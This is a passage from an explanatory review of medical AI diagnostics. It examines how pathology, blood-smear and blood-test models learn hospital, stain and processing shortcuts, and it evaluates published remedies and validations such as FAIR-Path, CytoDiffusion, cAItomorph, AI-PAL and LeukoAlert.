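The researchers' remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive training, which here aims to teach a network to give similar feature vectors to samples of the same cancer, whatever the patient's group, and different vectors to samples of different cancers. They report that this removed about 88% of the disparities and reduced the performance gaps by about 91% in 15 independent cohorts. The gaps could have shrunk because accuracy rose for the worse-served group or because it fell for the other group. To know which had happened, a hospital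 would need the accuracy for each group before and after this training.

### Removing the hospital signature

The simplest way to stop a network from using the stain is to balance the training data. The developer in the two-hospital example could keep 50 cancerous and 50 benign slides from each hospital. The stain would then no longer predict the label, but 800 of the 1,000 slides would go unused. Giving more weight to the rarer kind of slide from each hospital would keep all the slides in use, but the result would depend heavily on 100 of them. Most other remedies are designed to keep all the data.

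Larger and more varied pre-training sets seem to improve robustness. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the PathoROB study. There are exceptions, such as Phikon-v2, which learned from 460 million tiles but scored lower on de Jong's index than Phikon, which learned from 40 million. All 20 models in PathoROB still had robustness deficits.

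Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference slide. It takes little computation but corrects only colour, and tissue thickness and scanner sharpness also leave traces in the image. It may also have less effect than it used to. Schoenpflug (2026) notes in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* that normalising or varying the stain has less influence when researchers train only a small classifier on top of a frozen foundation model, because the encoder's feature vectors limit what the classifier can learn.

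Batch correction works on the feature vectors and, in its simplest form, subtracts each hospital's average. This can remove part of the disease signal if cancer is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign tissue. In the two-hospital example, its average is 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B. After subtraction, a cancer from A has the value 0.1 and a benign slide from B has −0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so ordinary variation between slides could easily hide it. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature cleanly after training, because the risk of cancer also differs between centres.

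The PathoROB researchers tested stain normalisation and batch correction together. Ebbert and Della Corte report that performance still dropped between medical centres. BIFOLD says the remedies tested substantially reduce the risk of hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate it.

Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the hospital from the feature vector, and penalises the main network whenever the prediction is right. It has the same problem as batch correction. In the two-hospital example, knowing only whether a slide shows cancer is enough to predict its hospital correctly 90% of the time. A feature vector that contained no information about the hospital would therefore also have to contain none about whether the slide shows cancer. Developers can reduce this conflict by applying the penalty separately to cancerous and benign slides, provided they have enough of both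 from each hospital.

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned the encoder itself, which means they continued training an existing model. The same procedure raised the average PathoROB index of ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its feature vectors for Camelyon were grouped by scanner, with the three hospitals that used the same scanner in a single group. Afterwards, vectors from different hospitals were mixed together, and those for tumour were separated from those for normal tissue. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new laboratories.

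Performance on other tasks improved only slightly, with the average score across 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations or survival, rising from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% increase in performance, but that figure is based on the models' rankings. The small gain is still notable, because removing the hospital signature could easily have removed useful information too. But Phikon's index on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so the hospital signature still dominated in that model.

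*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Fine-tuning raised the index by 0.05 to 0.37, bringing every model to about 0.9, while how well the vectors separated biological classes changed only slightly. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strongly altered images to train a small add-on to an existing model. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information and say the resulting features may be more robust.

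The index describes the feature vectors, but patients are affected only by the diagnoses made from them. Grisi and colleagues provide some evidence that the two are connected, since models that scored higher on their measure lost less accuracy when a classifier had learned a shortcut. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study, provides a more direct test by deliberately varying the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours. Several of the seven models tested, including Virchow, were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. A hospital could prepare such slides itself, at little cost compared with retraining an encoder. These results are consistent with the evidence of strong signatures, because a classifier trained on the same diagnoses under several stains is less likely to rely on any one stain.

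### Declining to give a result

If a signature can't be removed, software could at least withhold a diagnosis for slides on which it is likely to be wrong. TRUECAM, a framework for distinguishing the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, does this by checking whether a slide resembles the training data, removing tiles too ambiguous to help, and applying a statistical method called conformal prediction to the result. Its developers report that networks were more accurate with the framework and that differences between patient groups were smaller.

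Conformal prediction uses slides with known diagnoses to set a threshold for the network's confidence scores. For each new slide, the software lists every diagnosis that it cannot rule out at the chosen error rate. If the rate is 5%, the list will include the true diagnosis for at least 95% of slides on average. The software gives a result if the list contains only one type of cancer and otherwise refers the slide to a pathologist. A hospital can choose the error rate in advance, but a lower rate means more referrals.

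The guarantee holds only if new slides come from the same mix of cases as the slides used to set the threshold. In the two-hospital example, the network that relies only on the stain is wrong for 10% of the original slides. With an allowed error rate of 10%, it could diagnose every slide without abstaining and still meet the guarantee. If each hospital then sent equal numbers of cancerous and benign slides, the network would be wrong half the time and just as confident. Checking whether slides resemble the training data would not help, because the stains and scanners would not have changed. That check is better for detecting a new scanner or an unfamiliar type of tissue.

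## What networks learn from images of single cells

A blood smear gives a network much less information than a biopsy slide does. To make a smear, a technician spreads a drop of blood thinly on glass so that the cells lie separately, then stains it. According to *Deep Learning in Hematology*, commercial systems such as the CellaVision DM96 scan the part of the smear where cells lie close together without overlapping. They crop out each white blood cell and sort the crops into preliminary classes, which a trained technician then checks.

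A crop shows the size, shape and texture of the nucleus and the amount and colour of the cytoplasm around it, but not how cells fit together in tissue. That would be a serious loss for the prostate biopsy, because a single cell cannot show crowded glands. It matters less for leukaemia, because blood has no glands and the main sign in a smear is the blast, an immature white cell that normally stays in the bone marrow. Every crop also keeps the stain, so cell images can carry a hospital signature, as tissue images can.

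One smear supplies hundreds of single-cell images from the same patient, slide and stain, but the diagnosis applies to the patient as a whole. Suppose 100 of a leukaemia patient's 500 white cells are blasts and the other 400 look normal. If a developer labels all 500 "leukaemia", the network can't use visible signs of disease to fit the label on the 400 normal-looking cells, but it can fit the label by recognising the patient's stain. To avoid this, developers can have experts label each cell, or they can combine information from all the patient's cells before comparing the result with the diagnosis, as they do with tiles.

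The simplest way to diagnose a patient from classified cells is to count the abnormal ones. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Applications in Next Generation Cytopathology* describes BioPER, a system from the 1970s that triggered an alarm if 2% of the cells on a slide were abnormal. Such a rule needs a classifier with very high specificity, because one that wrongly flags 3% of normal cells would trigger the alarm for most healthy people.

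### PAPNET

PAPNET, a 1990s neural-network system that looked for abnormal cells in cervical (Pap) smears, left this last step to a person. The University of Florida (1996) cited studies in which ordinary screening missed as many as a third of abnormal cases. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, the system picked out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on each smear and enlarged them for a person to check. A false alarm therefore took only a glance to dismiss, but the reviewer would not see an abnormal cell that the network ranked below the top 128.

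In a test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET detected 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. Abnormal smears made up 43% of that test, far more than in routine screening. The FDA approved PAPNET in November 1995, but only to help recheck smears that a laboratory had already reported as negative (*Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System*, 1996).

The FDA later let the manufacturer claim that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times more missed abnormalities than rechecking the same number of smears by hand, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. Another comparison with manual rechecking found a gain of one abnormal smear per 913. Both figures could be right, because few smears reported as negative are abnormal, so even a several-fold increase in the number found can add few cases. At the planned price of about $20 a smear, a gain of one in 913 would cost over $18,000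 per extra abnormal smear.

Citeline's *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* described PAPNET's manufacturer as struggling to keep laboratories interested. The manufacturer filed for bankruptcy in March 1999. In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star* reports that competitors were then offering about $12 million for the intellectual property of a company once valued at $400 million. PAPNET's FDA approval is no longer in force. The product seems to have disappeared because too few laboratories would pay for it, not because anyone showed that its network was inaccurate.

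### Leukaemia cells from the same patients

Many developers of leukaemia networks use C-NMC 2019, a public collection of single-cell images for detecting acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Its training set has 10,661 labelled images from 73 people, about 146 per person. The leukaemic cells come from patients with the disease and the normal cells from people without it, so a network can label a cell correctly by recognising which person it came from. Several teams divided the images at random, which puts cells from the same person in both the training and test sets. One of these teams reported an accuracy of 97.89%.

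In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour (2026) tested five models on 1,867 images from 28 people, none of whose cells were used in training. The best was EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, with an average AUC of 0.88 over three training runs. Its accuracy was 82%, sensitivity 90% and specificity 67%.

To measure the effect of leakage directly, Albzour gave feature vectors from a frozen network to two classifiers that are not neural networks, and changed only how the images were divided. The last column below shows the classifiers' AUCs on the 28 new people.

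| Classifier | Images divided at random | Each person's images kept together | 28 new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.744 |
| Support vector machine | 0.916 | 0.878 | 0.781 |

Leakage raised the AUC by about 0.04. Albzour expects a larger effect in networks that adjust all their weights, since they could learn to recognise patients more closely, but did not test this. The fall in AUC from the third column to the fourth is two to three times the effect of leakage, and leakage cannot explain it because neither column has any. The 28 new people are a small sample and may differ from the 73 in the training set. Even for EfficientNet-B0, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.93. Leakage therefore probably accounts for only part of the gap between 97.89% and 82%, and these two figures also come from different networks.

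Some of the F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value, look better than they are because 65% of the test images show leukaemic cells. A program that always answered "leukaemia" would score 0.79. Three of the five models scored between 0.78 and 0.82 and wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the normal cells. EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.87, close to the 0.88 to 0.90 that two earlier teams achieved on the collection's official test set. But it flagged a third of normal cells, so under a 2% rule it would raise an alarm for almost every healthy person.

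Grad-CAM heatmaps for the benchmark were brightest over the cell body and nucleus, and Albzour takes this as evidence that the network relied on the cell's form. But as with tissue, the heatmaps cannot rule out that it relied on the stain. All the images came from the same acquisition process, so the benchmark could not show how the networks would perform at another laboratory.

### WBCBench 2026

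*WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that separated its data by patient from the start. Its 55,012 images came from 493 patients at one institution, and experts had sorted the cells into 13 types. The final test used 16,477 images from 148 patients. To imitate different scanners and settings, the organisers blurred many of the images, added noise, and changed their colour and brightness.

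They altered most of the training images in the same way, but more severely. In the second training set, 38% of the images had moderate or extreme changes, compared with 20% in the test set. The competition therefore tested whether networks could handle known kinds of damage, which is easier than handling images from a scanner that nobody had simulated.

The organisers ranked the 101 teams by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 cell types. The winning team scored 0.777 and the median was 0.656. The winners combined three foundation models and trained them further on the models' own predictions for the unlabelled test images. The winners did not see the correct answers, but a hospital would have to retrain the system on its own images to get the same benefit.

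The ten best teams did well on common cells and badly on several rare ones:

| Cell type | Test images | Average F1, ten best teams |
|---|---|---|
| Mature neutrophil | 8,188 | 0.98 |
| Lymphocyte | 4,269 | 0.96 |
| Blast | 902 | 0.87 |
| Promyelocyte | 48 | 0.50 |
| Band neutrophil | 138 | 0.42 |
| Plasma cell | 15 | 0.15 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles were rarity and similar appearance, not image damage alone. The good results on common cells support this, because those images were damaged too. The networks often confused ordinary neutrophils with band neutrophils, which are one step less mature. The rarity of some cells also makes the ranking of teams unreliable. The test had only two images of prolymphocytes, one of the 13 cell types, and getting both right instead of both wrong could raise a team's score by 0.077, which is more than the 0.073 between first and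 seventh place.

### CytoDiffusion

These networks learn what separates one cell type from another. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, instead model what each type looks like, using a network called CytoDiffusion. They started from Stable Diffusion, which generates images. In training, a program adds random noise to a compressed version of a cell image, and the network learns to predict that noise when given the cell's type. To classify a new cell, the program adds noise and has the network predict it once for every possible type. It then chooses the type that gives the smallest average error:

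ĉ = argmin_c E[ w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

ε is the noise that the program added, t sets the amount, and z_t is the noisy compressed image. ε_θ is the network's prediction for cell type c, w_t is a weight that depends on t, and E is the average over many rounds with fresh noise. The program drops unlikely types as it goes and needs 42 rounds on average, or 1.8 seconds per cell. At that speed, 500 cells would take 15 minutes.

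Deltadahl and colleagues collected 559,808 images from 2,904 smears at a Cambridge hospital, and experts labelled 4,996 of the images. Their model, CytoDiffusion, was 89.4% accurate on the labelled test images, compared with 87.9% for EfficientNetV2-M, a convolutional network. The paper gives the sizes of the training and test sets as percentages and does not mention keeping each patient's cells in the same set, so leakage between the sets may have raised both accuracies.

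CytoDiffusion's confidence in a result is the gap between the two smallest errors. On 1,000 test images, accuracy rose steadily with this confidence. CytoDiffusion's confidence also tracked individual experts' accuracy on each image better than the experts' own average confidence did. The experts were at a disadvantage because they had only four levels of confidence to choose from. "Accurate" meant agreeing with the expert consensus. This is good evidence that CytoDiffusion can pick out difficult cells for a person to check. LabMedica's *AI Tool Outperforms Doctors in Spotting Blood Cell Abnormalities* (2025) claims more in its title, but the test on abnormal cells compared CytoDiffusion with another network, not with doctors.

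In that test, Deltadahl and colleagues left all blasts out of the training data and checked whether CytoDiffusion's score would flag them as unfamiliar. It flagged 90.5% of blasts and did not flag 96.2% of normal cells. The other network, a vision transformer, flagged only 28.1% of blasts. At CytoDiffusion's rates, a healthy person with 500 white cells would have about 19 flagged. A patient whose white cells were 20% blasts would have about 106 flagged and would stand out. One with 1% blasts would have about 23 flagged, and chance variation could easily hide the difference from a healthy person.

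CytoDiffusion's clearest advantage was on images from other equipment. The 2024 preprint by Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, gives balanced accuracy, which here is the share of correct answers for each cell type, averaged across types. The developers trained the networks for the first column separately, with different settings.

| Network | Same equipment | New microscope and camera | New microscope, camera and stain |
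|---|---|---|---|
| CytoDiffusion | 97.9% | 98.4% | 85.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 98.4% | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Vision transformer | 97.3% | 96.8% | 62.3% |

A developer who tested only on the original equipment would have chosen EfficientNetV2-M. However, the last column is based on just 257 images. All three tests used five ordinary types of white cell, so they did not measure how well the networks would recognise leukaemia at another laboratory.

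Deltadahl and colleagues argue that modelling a cell's whole appearance discourages shortcuts. As evidence, they report that ten specialists could not tell generated cells from real ones and were right only 52.3% of the time. But to generate realistic images, the network must also learn how cells are stained. If every blast in the training data came from one laboratory, the network could learn that laboratory's stain as part of what a blast looks like.

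### cAItomorph

*AI-based hematological malignancy prediction from peripheral blood smears* (Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues, 2026) describes cAItomorph, a system trained on each patient's diagnosis instead of on labels for individual cells. The Munich Leukemia Laboratory had based these diagnoses on bone marrow and genetic tests as well as on the appearance of cells. A foundation model called DinoBloom turns the image of each white blood cell into 768 numbers. A transformer then combines the results for 500 cells into one list of 512 numbers, and a classifier assigns the patient to one of eight groups. Six groups are malignant, one is healthy, and one is for "reactive" changes, such as those caused by infection.

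The system was trained on 1,634 people and tested on 409 others from the same laboratory. It chose the right diagnosis group for 72% of the people tested. It separated malignant from non-malignant cases with an AUC of 0.97, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 83%. Its errors on acute myeloid leukaemia make medical sense. It assigned 9 of 37 patients with the disease to a related group of bone marrow disorders, and all the patients it misclassified had fewer than 20% blasts in their blood.

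Dasdelen and colleagues suggest using cAItomorph to decide who needs a bone marrow aspiration, in which a doctor draws marrow out through a needle. Among the test patients who had an aspiration, 13.5% had only reactive changes. Using the network to select patients would have lowered that share to 8.7% without missing any of the 46 acute leukaemias.

The benefit looks smaller when counted in people. The test set had 268 patients with malignant disease, 42 with reactive changes and 99 healthy stem cell donors. The reported rates imply about 24 false alarms, nearly all among the reactive patients, since the network correctly classified almost every donor. It would therefore have spared about 18 of the 42 reactive patients an aspiration, but failed to recommend one for about 16 patients with malignant disease. The specificity of 83% is high largely because the test set included the donors. It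 was below 50% among the reactive patients, the group a doctor would be unsure about.

Dasdelen and colleagues also tested cAItomorph on two collections that they call external. In the first, it identified acute leukaemia in 94% of 129 patients, but those smears also came from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. In the second, which had a distinctly different stain, the network classed every patient as having a malignant disease but recognised only 76% as having acute leukaemia. Dasdelen and colleagues say the system still needs a prospective study at several centres.

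### Labels from the cell, the patient and the laboratory

A network trained on experts' labels for each cell can learn to reproduce their categories, including blasts, but it is not trained to recognize signs of disease that the experts have not named. Deltadahl and colleagues point out that some cell types are defined only by how they look to experts, with no independent test to confirm them. If experts disagree about the boundary between band and mature neutrophils, a more accurate network cannot resolve the disagreement, because its accuracy is measured by how often it agrees with the experts.

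Patient labels allow a network to find signs that nobody has named. cAItomorph detected 77% of plasma cell cancers, although doctors cannot usually see these diseases in a blood smear. It may have found a real trace of the cancers, or it may have recognised the anaemia they often cause, since it could also estimate a patient's haemoglobin from the same images (correlation 0.67). It did better than models that used only cell counts, age and sex, but those models did not include haemoglobin. Testing it on patients with similar haemoglobin levels would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

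Sometimes the label also identifies the laboratory, for example when a developer takes leukaemic cells from one public collection and normal cells from another. A network can then rely on the stain alone, as with biopsy slides. A test set without healthy people causes a similar problem. Everyone in cAItomorph's second outside collection had leukaemia, so a network that called every smear with an unfamiliar stain malignant would also have been right every time. To rule this out, the developers would need smears that the same laboratory had prepared from healthy people.

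## What models learn from blood tests

Blood results can reveal where and why a doctor ordered the tests, even though they contain no stain for a model to recognise. Each result depends on the patient's body, the analyser and how long the sample waited before analysis. It also exists only because somebody decided to test that patient, so missing results carry information too. According to *Characterizing and managing missing structured data in electronic health records*, missing values often outnumber recorded ones.

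Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how well these ordering decisions predict three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of test, they fitted additive models, which are not neural networks, to the patients' age, sex and race, plus either the test's result or its timing. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's last such test. Result or timing improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them (68%).

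Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night unless the patient is already ill. The timing of the test also predicted survival better than the result did for several tumour markers (proteins that some cancers release into the blood). This was true of PSA, CEA, CA15-3, CA19-9 and alpha-fetoprotein, but not of CA125.

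Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models to predict survival rather than a cancer diagnosis. Part of the effect may also be biological, because some blood values vary over the day. Still, a cancer model trained on hospital records could easily learn to detect when a doctor suspects cancer. That would inflate its accuracy on stored cases without helping patients whose cancer nobody suspects yet. It would also make the model depend on local practices, such as a clinic's opening hours.

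Missing values can work in the same way. A hospital might measure fibrinogen, a clotting protein, only when a doctor suspects a particular leukaemia. A decision-tree program such as XGBoost learns from the training data which branch to follow when a value is missing, so it can learn that a patient with no fibrinogen result probably doesn't have that leukaemia. This clue disappears at a hospital that measures fibrinogen in everyone. Developers can fill each gap with a typical value, but then the model treats untested patients as if they had normal results.

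### AI-PAL

AI-PAL is a model that uses routine blood results to distinguish three kinds of acute leukaemia. Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) and acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) start in different families of white cells. Acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) is a form of AML that disturbs clotting and can cause fatal bleeding within days. Most patients who survive the first weeks of APL do very well, so identifying it quickly from tests that every hospital can run could save lives.

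The model uses XGBoost rather than a neural network. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Alcazer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a machine-learning model based on laboratory parameters*, developed the model with data from 1,410 adults at six French university hospitals. They trained it on 477 patients from two of the hospitals, then tested it on 202 other patients from those two and 731 from the other four. They also chose cutoffs above which a prediction would count as confident. With these cutoffs, the model made between two and four wrong predictions for each type of leukaemia. However, they had set the cutoffs using all 1,410 patients, including the test patients, so those error counts are not an external validation.

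Two later studies applied the finished model elsewhere:

| Patients | AUC, AML | AUC, ALL | AUC, APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| French validation cohorts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Essen, Germany | 0.71 | 0.67 | – |
| 20 centres, all adults | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 20 centres, confident predictions only | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The Essen figures come from Sauer, Rostalski and colleagues (2024), in *Why Implementing Machine Learning Algorithms in Clinical Routine Is Not a Plug-and-Play Operation*. They simulated a deployment by running AI-PAL on the records of 545 inpatients with newly diagnosed, untreated acute leukaemia. With the French cutoffs, the model did not confidently identify any of the 104 ALL cases. It confidently classified nine of them as AML and one as APL, so a doctor would have seen some of its errors marked as confident predictions.

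AML was more common at Essen than in the French data (78.5% of cases against 53.0%), but that alone should barely affect the AUC, which compares random pairs of patients. The blood values must have separated the diseases less well. Typical monocyte counts, for instance, were 0.1 billion per litre at Essen and 0.5 billion in the French data. Sauer and colleagues also chose new cutoffs for Essen, which raised the number of confident diagnoses from 98 to 160, according to the full version of their study, *Why implementing machine learning algorithms in the clinic is not a plug-and-play solution*. The AUCs stayed the same, because they do not depend on the cutoffs.

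*International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* (Turki, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covered 6,206 patients, including 1,746 children, from 20 centres in 16 countries. The AUCs for adults with confident predictions look at least as good as the French ones, except for ALL. But the cutoffs excluded between 70.8% and 92.5% of the adults, and the model would have given no answer for them. Leaving out low-confidence cases raises the AUC of any model that tends to be less confident on hard cases. The row for all adults is a better guide to how the model would perform in a hospital that needs an answer for everyone.

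Turki and colleagues also examined which blood values influenced the model's predictions. Low fibrinogen favoured APL, which makes medical sense because the disease uses up clotting proteins. But the model also classed a few AML patients with poor clotting as APL, and the researchers warn that blood-thinning drugs such as warfarin, which disturb clotting tests, may interfere with it. A high monocyte count favoured AML, and the model regularly mistook ALL for AML when the count was high. The average monocyte count in ALL was 3.90 billion per litre in the international data and 0.49 billion in the French data. Patients may differ between countries, but Turki and colleagues note that the centres also used analysers with different kinds of sensor, and automated counters can mistake leukaemic blasts for monocytes.

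Missing tests had the clearest effect in Antananarivo, Madagascar, where the records contained no results for clotting or for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that rises when many cells die. The AUC for APL there was 0.63, compared with 0.98 in Salamanca. Several hospitals in poorer countries, among those a cheap test was meant to help, told the researchers that they do not routinely pay for clotting tests.

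### The outlier filter

To give answers to more patients, Turki and colleagues replaced the confidence cutoff with a filter for unusual blood results that combines two standard methods. An isolation forest splits the data at random values and treats a patient as an outlier if a few splits separate her from everyone else. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a patient with the density around her 20 nearest neighbours. The researchers fitted both methods to patients whose AI-PAL predictions had at least 90% confidence, then applied them to the rest.

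Among those less confident predictions, the filter raised the AUC for AML from 0.72 to 0.84. Turki and colleagues say it excluded only 12.1% of patients, but their detailed results suggest a higher share. The filter removed 55% of the wrong predictions and 24% of the correct ones, so it must have removed at least 24% of the predictions in that test. The 12.1% may refer to a larger group of patients. Either way, the filter excluded far fewer than the original cutoffs did.

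The test divided patients by confidence rather than by hospital, so the patients who defined "usual" results and those in the test could have come from the same centres. It therefore does not show how the filter would perform at a new hospital. A version of AI-PAL for children has the same limitation. Retraining on four-fifths of the children raised the AUC for ALL from 0.75 to 0.95, but the other fifth came from the same collection.

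### Adding patients without leukaemia

AI-PAL's probabilities for three types of leukaemia always add up to 100%, so it rates one of them as most likely even if a doctor enters the results of a patient with a severe infection. The French study could not measure this kind of error, because all its patients had leukaemia. At Essen, Sauer and colleagues added some patients with other blood diseases, and the model classed 2 of 18 with mantle cell lymphoma and 3 of 39 with myelodysplastic syndrome as AML.

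AI-PAL has an outlier filter that can exclude such patients. It excluded 87.9% of those whose white cell count was raised for another reason, and 78.4% of those with a low count. In an emergency department where 10 of 1,000 patients with raised counts have acute leukaemia, the filter would still let through about 120 of the other 990, and AI-PAL would label each of them with a type of leukaemia.

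Distinguishing leukaemia from everything else is a different task from telling its types apart, and to learn it a model needs training data that includes patients without leukaemia. In *Multicenter validation of an explainable machine-learning model for APL, AMoL, and ALL*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 9,398 patients with confirmed leukaemia and state that they were not screening people with suspected disease.

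LeukoAlert, which a Chinese group described in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026, is designed to screen for leukaemia using 72 measurements from a complete blood count, the routine test that counts and sizes blood cells. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the group used 446,558 records from 203,284 people at seven institutions, and that the AUC for distinguishing leukaemia from no leukaemia reached 0.996. Liu (2026), in *LeukoAlert-project*, describes a training set of just over 20,000 records and a validation set of over 300,000 from other centres, which is an unusually large external test.

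On 58,481 unselected records from routine care, the AUC was 0.969. This means that, when comparing a patient with leukaemia to one without, the model ranked about 30 in 1,000 pairs the wrong way round instead of 4. Leukaemia is also rare. If 1 person in 1,000 had it, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would be correct in fewer than 2% of its alarms.

A high AUC is less impressive when the controls, the people without the disease, are easy to tell apart from the patients. *Leukemia can be Effectively Early Predicted in Routine Physical Examination* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,230 newly diagnosed leukaemia patients with 1,300 healthy people, using decision trees and a support vector machine instead of neural networks. This comparison is easy because many newly diagnosed patients have blood counts that no healthy person has. *A three-parameter complete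 blood count triage tool for monocytosis* (Xu and Wu, 2026) set a harder task by including only patients with raised monocytes, in whom infection and leukaemia can look alike.

*A Machine Learning Model to Successfully Predict Future Diagnosis* (2021) studied chronic myeloid leukaemia in people who had all been sent for the genetic test that detects it. Doctors had suspected the disease in the controls too, which made them harder to tell apart from the patients. MDedge's *Prediagnosis blood cell counts predict CML development up to 5 years earlier* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 for blood counts taken at diagnosis, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for counts taken two to five years earlier. A high score at diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that a model can find the disease early.

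Testing a simple rule on the same blood counts would show how much of LeukoAlert's AUC comes from obvious cases. For a rule with only a yes-or-no result, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a rule flags anyone with a very high white cell count or very few platelets, and detects 85% of leukaemias. If it wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, its AUC is 0.92. If it wrongly flags 15% of hospital patients without leukaemia, its AUC is 0.85. A model's contribution is its improvement on the rule's AUC in the same people. Dawood and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured slide networks against the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

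Laboratories already use such rules. At the Thai laboratory in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, fixed criteria held back 19,540 of 63,201 blood counts in a year for manual review, including 358 with blasts. TechFeed reports that LeukoAlert found unsuspected leukaemia in patients outside haematology wards. That would be its most valuable use if the laboratory's existing flags had missed those patients.

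### The ovarian cancer protein test

Suitable controls are not enough if the laboratory handles their samples differently from the patients' samples. In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues described a blood test for ovarian cancer in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, published in *The Lancet*. They analysed each woman's serum with a mass spectrometer, which separates charged molecules by their ratio of mass to charge. This produced a curve with about 15,000 points. They did not know which proteins the peaks represented, but they thought the pattern alone might be enough for a diagnosis.

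A search program then compared samples from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without. It combined a genetic algorithm with a clustering method and was not a layered neural network. The program tried many small sets of points, kept and recombined those that best separated the two groups, and ended with a set of five points. Using these points on 116 further samples, it identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer. Even at that accuracy, if 1 in 2,500 women screened had the disease, the test would produce more than 100 false alarms for every cancer.

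The group put spectra from this experiment and two later ones online. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes analysed all three sets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (2004). They found that the points in the spectra that separated cancers from controls in one experiment did not separate them in the others. In one experiment they found signs that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through. In another they could separate the cancers from the controls using parts of the spectra that contained only instrument noise. A tumour protein cannot change this noise, so the laboratory had probably processed the two groups differently.

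Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the original analysis exactly, because somebody had already subtracted the background from the spectra for two of the experiments. They concluded that much of the structure in the data could come from sample processing, though without an exact rerun they did not prove that the five points were an artefact. The 116 test samples could not have exposed a processing artefact, since they came from the same experiment as the training samples. The company Correlogic had planned to sell a test based on the approach, called OvaCheck, but the FDA intervened in 2004 and the test never reached the market.

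The usual protection is to randomly distribute cancer and control samples across days, machines and chips, so that any drift in the equipment affects both groups alike. This takes little extra work, but the laboratory has to do it before running the first sample, because no later analysis can fully separate the effects of the disease from those of the day the sample was measured.

### The retracted microbiome study

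Data processing can also create a signal after the laboratory work is finished. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore et al., 2020), published in *Nature*, reported that traces of microbial DNA could distinguish 33 types of cancer, often almost perfectly. Poore and colleagues took sequencing data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the source of de Jong and colleagues' slides, set aside the DNA fragments that matched the human genome, and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. They adjusted the resulting counts for differences between sequencing centres, then trained boosted decision trees to recognise each cancer. They also reported that microbial DNA could distinguish blood samples from 100 people with cancer from those of 69 people without it.

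*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi et al., 2023) reanalysed the data and found two faults. The first was that the program used to match DNA fragments to genomes had counted millions of human fragments as bacterial, because some microbial genomes in public databases contain stretches of human DNA by mistake.

The second fault created the signal that the models used. In a simplified example, a microbe is undetected in every sample, so all its counts are zero. The program converts counts to a logarithmic scale, and since zero has no logarithm, it first adds a small constant. Every sample might then have the value −1. To remove differences between centres, the program then subtracts 0.5 from samples from one centre and adds 0.5 to those from another, giving values of −1.5 and −0.5. If the first centre supplied mostly adrenal tumours and the second mostly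 lung tumours, a model can use these values to distinguish the two cancers, even though the microbe was not detected in either.

Gihawi and colleagues found such tags in the real data. One of the most useful features for recognising an adrenal cancer was a virus that infects shrimp, although the virus was absent from the original counts for that cancer. Testing on held-back samples did not reveal the problem, because the same processing had given them the same tags. *Nature* retracted the study in June 2024, after other researchers had used its data in more than a dozen papers. The classifiers' developers still maintain that cancers have distinct microbial signals, and they have published a new analysis with revised methods. The original classifiers are no longer evidence for that claim, though the retraction does not disprove it.

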